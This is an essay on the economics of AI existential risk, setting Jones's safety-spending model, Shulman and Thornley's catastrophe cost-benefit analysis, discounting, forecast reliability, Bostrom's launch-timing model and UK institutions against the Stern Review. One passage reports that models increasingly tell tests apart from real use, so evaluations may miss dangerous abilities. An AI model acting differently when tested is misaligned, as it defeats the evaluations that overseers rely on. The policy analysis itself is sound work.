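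*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), uses the value of a statistical life adopted by American agencies, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, this comes to between 5 and 10 percent of income a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

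People should pay such sums only if the money actually removes the risk. In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and safety for one period, after which it either dies out or survives. At the best level of spending,

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is what an average American's remaining years are worth, about 180 times a year's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, so society should spend a little under 2 percent of GDP.

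Effectiveness itself depends on how much society has already spent. Jones therefore uses a formula for the remaining risk, with p for the probability of extinction (he writes it as δ, but it is a one-time risk and has nothing to do with time preference):

p(x) = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀e^(−αx)

Here p₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, x is spending, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline, p₀ is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The danger is ten years away, and Jones discounts welfare by 1 percent a year and gives no weight to anyone not yet born.

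The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
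| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger 5 years away | 16.9% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% |

The discount rate matters less than most of these. In Jones's equations, with the value of life held at $10 million, the best spending is about 17 percent of GDP if welfare is discounted at the Review's 0.1 percent a year, and about 14 percent at Nordhaus's old value of 3 percent. Spending falls when the danger is 20 years away mostly for reasons other than discounting: society can spread the cost over more years, and people will have fewer years left to lose.

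Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending stops being worthwhile once the risk falls below about 0.24 percent. Each run calculates the best policy for someone who already knows the risk and how well spending works, so the average isn't quite advice to a government.

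The model's weak point is α, because Jones has no data on how far safety spending reduces the risk. He sets the effect of the first billion dollars by assuming what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. Nobody knows how researchers could usefully spend 15.8 percent of American GDP, which is more than $4 trillion a year. The value of a statistical life is also estimated from people's choices about small risks, often around one in 10,000, and may not hold for a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact right number. Jones's model still makes it hard to defend spending nothing, provided the risk is near 1 percent and safety work has some effect.

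### A package that costs $400 billion

Carl Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same idea to policies against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the coming century, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these give a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. Since the world population is below 9 billion, such a catastrophe would kill more than half of all people, so an average American's chance of dying in one in the next ten years is about 1 percent.

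Shulman and Thornley estimate that their package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

- 0.1 points × 5/9 × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 lives saved on average
- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers throughout. They used the lowest value of life in the Department of Transportation's range, $7 million, and what was then the highest official discount rate, 7 percent. They also assumed that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, although the cost comes first. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are alive today, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, alone covers the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points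 more realistic. With that reduction, a value of life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

On the cautious numbers, the package passes at any discount rate below about 12 percent, far above any rate Stern's critics proposed. It would fail if it reduced the risk by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, because the benefit would be only $65 billion. Shulman and Thornley support the larger figure by imagining thousands of worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgment, though they call it a low bar and may well be right.

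The result also shows little about AI in particular, because most of the money goes to defences against pandemics. The AI part, mainly research on safety and governance, costs up to $10 billion. At a 7 percent discount rate, it would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. A policy that delayed advanced AI for years would cost far more and would need its own calculation.

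### People who would never exist

Extinction also prevents every later birth. That loss has no end, so δ matters even if extinction is only months away. If population and welfare per person stay constant, the discounted value of the whole future is 1/δ years of today's welfare. That is 1,000 years at the Review's 0.1 percent, 67 years at 1.5 percent, and 33 years at 3 percent. The loss is therefore thirty times as large at the lowest rate as at the highest.

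Jones tests a modest version by adding one future generation as large as today's population. He values each of their lives at twice an average American's remaining years, which raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. If the population is stable and people live 80 years, a δ of about 1.25 percent gives all future generations together the weight of one such generation. The Review's 0.1 percent gives them the weight of 12.5, and Jones's equations then give optimal spending of about 49 percent of GDP. At 3 percent, they give about 20 percent. The choice of δ therefore changes the answer by almost 30 percentage points, compared with only 3 when just the living counted.

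Before choosing δ, an economist has to decide whether people who never exist lose anything. This is a question in population ethics, the part of philosophy about how many people there should be. On the total view, an extra happy life makes the world better, so extinction destroys an enormous amount of value. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. The additional term is then zero at any δ. Climate economists could mostly avoid this question because the Review's model used the same population with or without emission cuts.

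Shulman and Thornley leave the unborn out of their calculation for political reasons. Many people reject the premise that a future without people would be an overwhelming loss. Governments that acted on this premise would have to accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in the risk, for instance by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would not keep such a government in office. This is a good reason to begin with the interests of the living, but it doesn't show that the unborn count for nothing.

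If an AI catastrophe comes late, the original dispute over the Review applies again. Jones's average American is 40 and has about 40 years to live, so she would lose almost nothing in a catastrophe in 2065. Most of the victims would be people born after 2026. They will exist whichever view of population ethics is right, and how much their losses count today depends on the discount rate, as it does for the victims of climate change. At 6 percent, their losses count for a sixth as much as they do at Stern's rate. The same is true if AI arrives in 2030 but the disaster takes several decades to unfold.

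Fast growth could also make discounting matter even for losses a decade away. In earlier work, Jones considered AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year. The Ramsey rule, with δ at 0.1 percent, would then give a discount rate of about 10 percent if η is 1 and 20 percent if η is 2. A $1,000 loss in ten years would be valued today at $364 at the lower rate and $134 at the higher. This applies to losses of a fixed amount of money, but the value people put on their lives would rise with their incomes, which offsets some or all of the extra discounting.

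### When a policy changes the discount rate

Stern's team could treat δ, their yearly chance of extinction, as fixed at 0.1 percent. A policy meant to prevent extinction changes δ itself. Suppose it halves the yearly risk for good, with population and welfare again constant:

Without the policy: δ = 0.1%, and the expected future is 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 years.

With the policy: δ = 0.05%, and the expected future is 1 ÷ 0.0005 = 2,000 years.

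An analyst who uses 0.1 percent on both lines misses the entire benefit. The policy also makes other long-term investments more valuable. With the Review's values for growth and η, the discount rate falls from 1.4 to 1.35 percent, and preventing $1,000 of climate damage a century from now is worth $259 today instead of $247.

Most AI policies would reduce the risk for a limited period. Jones's baseline is a 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years, which matches the Review's 0.1 percent a year. His best policy makes a one-time cut of a third of a percentage point in that risk. If humanity survives the decade and the risk afterwards is 0.1 percent a year, it will last another 1,000 years on average, so the policy adds about 3.3 years to its expected future. The gain falls to about four months if the later risk is 1 percent a year, because humanity would then last only another 100 years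 on average. Counting the unborn therefore makes a safety policy most valuable to someone who thinks the danger is high now and will soon pass. Jones cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in such a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them.

For the same reason, a constant δ poorly represents a danger concentrated in a few years. Suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction in the next decade, after which the yearly risk returns to 0.1 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving the century is about 82 percent. If an economist turns the first decade's risk into a permanent δ of about 1 percent, that chance drops to 35 percent, and she wrongly discards more than half the value of everything that happens a century from now, including the benefits of cutting emissions. Jones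 avoids this error by modeling spending on AI safety as changing a separate probability of survival and leaving the other extinction risks in the ordinary discount factor.

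## Damage estimates, costs and official reviews in the case for AI precautions

Jones assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction because nobody can measure the actual risk. Stern's team also had to guess at the worst outcomes, but they could start from a long record of rising temperatures and studies of what 2 or 3°C of warming would do to farms, coasts and health.

AI researchers mostly measure what systems can do rather than the harm they cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. No formula turns that figure into deaths or lost income, because the harm depends on who uses a system, what it tries to do and which safeguards surround it. AI research therefore lacks even an unreliable equivalent of the Review's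 damage exponent.

### Estimates of catastrophe

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
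|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

In another 2022 survey, which Quartz cited in *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the median expert put the chance of an existential disaster at 10 percent. Ord also estimated 10 percent for the coming century, a figure Shulman and Thornley used. These estimates predate most of the recent progress in AI. Superforecasters underestimated that progress, so their estimates of the danger may also have been too low, although fast progress does not by itself make a system dangerous.

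When the danger from AI is near, disagreement about its probability matters as much as disagreement about discounting did for the climate. A risk estimate of 10 percent is a hundred times an estimate of 0.1 percent, and the values that Stern's and Weitzman's discount rates give to a loss a century away differ by about the same factor. In Jones's simplest formula, with an effectiveness of 0.01, society should spend about 0.2 percent of GDP on safety if the risk is 0.1 percent, and about 15 percent if the risk is 10 percent.

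Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on such numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small ones and applying physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, which people usually trust only if the forecaster has a good record.

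Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is little evidence that their estimates for rare disasters are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell from the scores that the first is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting, which would push estimates of AI risk up.

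This is a convincing objection to treating the estimates as precise but, as a reader replied beneath the essay, uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a prediction about an unprecedented event. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for burdensome restrictions, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

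The disagreement about the size of the risk matters more for an expensive policy than for a cheap one. Shulman and Thornley's AI programme costs up to $10 billion and is worth that cost if it lowers the risk by one in 65,000. That is 1.5 percent of a 0.1 percent risk and a far smaller share of a 10 percent risk, so people at both ends of the range could support it. A policy that cost Americans 5 percent of GDP for ten years, or about $15 trillion, would have to lower the risk by about 2.3 percentage points on the same assumptions. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would have to reject that policy even if it eliminated the risk, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should accept it if it removes a quarter of the risk.

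Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The cheap programme might qualify, but policies chosen this way could be much too weak if the risk is 10 percent.

A government that can't choose between estimates of 0.1 and 10 percent could average them. If it thinks both are equally likely to be right, the average is about 5 percent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects that averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. The essay's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, and Bates thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. Bates may be right, but the average can still be useful for deciding on precautions, just as a fire insurer sets premiums by the average loss even though most houses never burn. As with Weitzman's averaging of discount rates, the extreme figure largely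 determines the average, so the result depends on how much trust the 10 percent estimate deserves.

Another reader pointed out that climate economists have a clear baseline in business as usual, where firms have no reason to cut their emissions. AI companies do have a reason to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that do what they ask. Two forecasters who both put the risk from AI at 5 percent may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work. Policymakers cannot learn from a single estimate what any precaution would achieve, but forecasters could estimate the risk under two specified policies and compare the answers. The reader therefore went too far in concluding that such probabilities are useless for policy.

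### What waiting would cost

Stern's 1 percent of GDP paid for cleaner energy. Slowing AI could cost much more if AI would otherwise cure diseases and extend lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs that benefit against the danger, counting only people who are alive today. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left. A safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and raise that to 1,400 years. Launching it at once increases life expectancy if

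(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any p below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a pure time preference of 3 percent, the limit falls to about 44 percent, because most of the extra years are centuries away. A higher rate weakened the case for precautions in the climate dispute, but it strengthens the case here. Bostrom notes that this effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. He also concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although the formula values accepting and declining equally.

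Developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated without discounting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
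| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. Bostrom's equations imply that developers should launch when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying now, m₁ is the chance after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent and m₁ at 0.07 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best moment to launch comes when it reaches about 19 percent, whether it started at 20 or 80 percent. If it halves every year, the best moment comes at 3.4 percent.

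An annual death rate (m₀) of 2.5 percent is too high for a short delay. Bostrom chose it to give people an average of 40 remaining years if the chance of dying never changed with age. But he also reports that 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. Using that rate in the formula lowers the launch point from 19 to 6 percent and lengthens the wait from 9 to 20 years when risk starts at 50 percent. The right answer lies between the results for the two rates, because today's population would die faster as it aged.

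Counting future generations would lengthen the wait again. If a government cared only about humanity's survival, accepted the Stern Review's 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, and expected a safe superintelligence to remove that danger, it would launch once the risk from launching had fallen to about 0.9 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that would take about 38 years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best from this perspective, but his new paper leaves it for later work. His 97 percent limit therefore depends on one ethical position and on very hopeful assumptions about medicine.

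In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a system with human-level abilities exists, because researchers can then test it directly. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Nobody has observed this speedup, and the plan works only if the developers can contain the system while they study it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

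Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. The work could move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He prefers a pause by a leading company, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the leaders' advantage at only a few months, which may not be enough time for the safety work.

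In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. The evaluators fit Bostrom's plan well, since the best launch date in his models depends on the results of safety tests. Coordination could give a leading company more time than its own lead allows. But Bostrom's models give much less support to slowing all development before human-level systems exist, and in many of his scenarios the best policy is to speed up that stage.

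### Adopting slowly while learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly firms should adopt a technology whose dangers society will understand better later. In their model, adoption should ideally start slowly and then speed up. Unregulated firms adopt too fast because they keep the profit while other people bear part of the damage. The same externality is central to Stern's argument, but there the damage comes from greenhouse gases rather than misuse of AI.

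The most surprising result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* is that faster technical growth can justify slower adoption. This holds when the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, and the paper's later version adds that the damage must be large. The likely reason is that early adopters gain only a few extra years of output, while irreversible damage keeps growing with the technology. For example, yearly damage of $1 billion would grow to about $1.5 billion after twenty years if the technology grows by 2 percent a year, and to $6.7 billion if it grows by 10 percent.

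Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule applied equally to every industry helps but is generally not enough. Quartz describes their suggestion as a tax on machine learning plus limits on its use in particular sectors. Their economic model concerns the use of AI across the economy, so it doesn't show whether a company should stop training a new system.

Gans (2024) challenges the assumption that society can learn about a technology's harms by waiting. If people discover the harms only by using the technology, early adoption reveals them sooner, while firms can still stop. He also cites evidence that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible, so legal caution can prevent useful inventions. His argument works well for mistakes that people can see and correct, such as bad medical advice, but badly for a disaster that leaves no second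 chance.

The prospect of better evidence can support a gentle start to emission cuts but a strict start to AI regulation. Under Weitzman's middle course, waiting for evidence meant accepting more risk, because emissions continued in the meantime. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society uses less of the risky technology while it waits.

Other officials and economists doubt that governments should try to slow AI at all. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation reviewed the economic literature in *Artificial intelligence* and concluded that policy should focus less on slowing technical progress and more on shaping its direction. Because the harms are new and perhaps irreversible, it recommends supervised trials and staged deployment over fixed rules written in advance. Staged deployment also slows adoption, so the ministry disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less than its conclusion suggests.

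### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

When critics found wrong hurricane figures in the Stern Review, its defenders could point out that the PAGE2002 model had never used them. Nobody can defend most estimates of AI risk this way, because forecasters read about incidents and test results and then choose a probability by judgment. If one of those sources turns out to be wrong, no one can remove it and recalculate the estimate.

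Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that build AI. Bengio and colleagues cite the companies' own security analyses when they report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. They also report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence of danger than a finding that the models would give such help. Stern's team blurred a similar distinction between exposure to water shortages and harm from them.

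A company's interests can bias its reports in either direction. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which may attract investors, but alarming test results can bring regulation. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. Readers of these reports need to know who designed the test, who ran it and what the company withheld. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on the speed of its research, so outsiders could not check the most important data.

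Government testers can help check AI models. Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Hope offered to re-run PAGE2002 for the Review's critics, but an AI company may refuse outsiders similar access for commercial or security reasons. An official tester with a legal right to see the model could then check it and publish dated corrections, which the Treasury failed to do for the hurricane table.

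The forecast of disaster losses also shows how much a projection depends on how a trend is extended. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew at least threefold in a year, from under ten minutes to half an hour. Five more years of tripling would bring it to about 120 hours, while yearly doubling would bring it to 16. Stern's team extended their trend too steeply, but an AI forecaster who assumed yearly doubling would probably have predicted too little growth. By the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had recorded a model at 3.1 hours on a similar measure, already ahead of both projections.

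### Who would write a Stern Review of AI?

No finance minister appears to have asked for a comparison of the cost of an AI catastrophe with the cost of preventing one. Two official projects cover parts of the subject. The International AI Safety Report assesses AI's dangers, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a new unit that will study AI's economic effects.

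| | Stern Review | International AI Safety Report | AI Economics Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Treasury team under the head of the Government Economic Service | More than 30 independent writers under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Joint unit of the Treasury and the technology department |
| Origin | Request from Gordon Brown | Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit | UK government, June 2026 |
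| Subject | Cost of climate change and of limiting it | AI's abilities, its risks and ways to manage them | Productivity, jobs, firms and incomes |
| Cost-benefit comparison of precautions | Yes | No chapter on it | Not among its announced tasks |
| Policy recommendations | Yes | None | Research to inform policy |

The safety report resembles the IPCC's assessments more than the Stern Review. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, who comment on drafts but do not endorse any policy. Acemoglu and Narayanan are among its senior advisers, and Kapoor is one of its writers, so its contributors include people who disagree about how governments should use estimates of AI risk. This breadth makes the report hard to dismiss as the work of one camp, but it also explains why the report has no damage estimate like Stern's "5 to 20 percent" for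 ministers to quote.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Unlike Weitzman, who said what would make him stop waiting, Bengio and colleagues leave governments to decide when to act.

Stern had the Treasury's authority behind him, but today's Treasury is committed to rapid AI adoption. AJ Bell's *UK Chancellor Rachel Reeves prepares to commit to AI drive* reports that Reeves was expected to promise "the fastest AI adoption in the G7" and a £500 million fund for British AI. The Treasury may therefore be reluctant to commission a study of catastrophic AI risk, although a warning from such a strong supporter of AI would carry unusual weight.

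MPs have asked for narrower work. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* describes a report in which the Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the financial regulator to test how firms would cope with market shocks caused by automated systems. A stress test doesn't require the probability of a shock, because the tester assumes the shock happens and looks at which firms would fail. Officials could test power grids or hospitals in the same way.

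A full review would need more than that, because ministers also have to decide how much delay or spending to accept. Economists could not credibly estimate the total damage, but they could calculate how much each precaution would have to reduce the risk to justify its delay or expense. For example, suppose superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths, as Bostrom's most hopeful readers might expect. During a six-month pause, about 31 million people, or 0.4 percent of the world's population, would then die who would otherwise have lived. Leaving aside lost income and later generations, the pause would be worthwhile if the extra testing lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1 percent would reject the pause, while someone who puts it at 10 percent would accept it if testing removed more than about one twenty-fifth of that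 risk.
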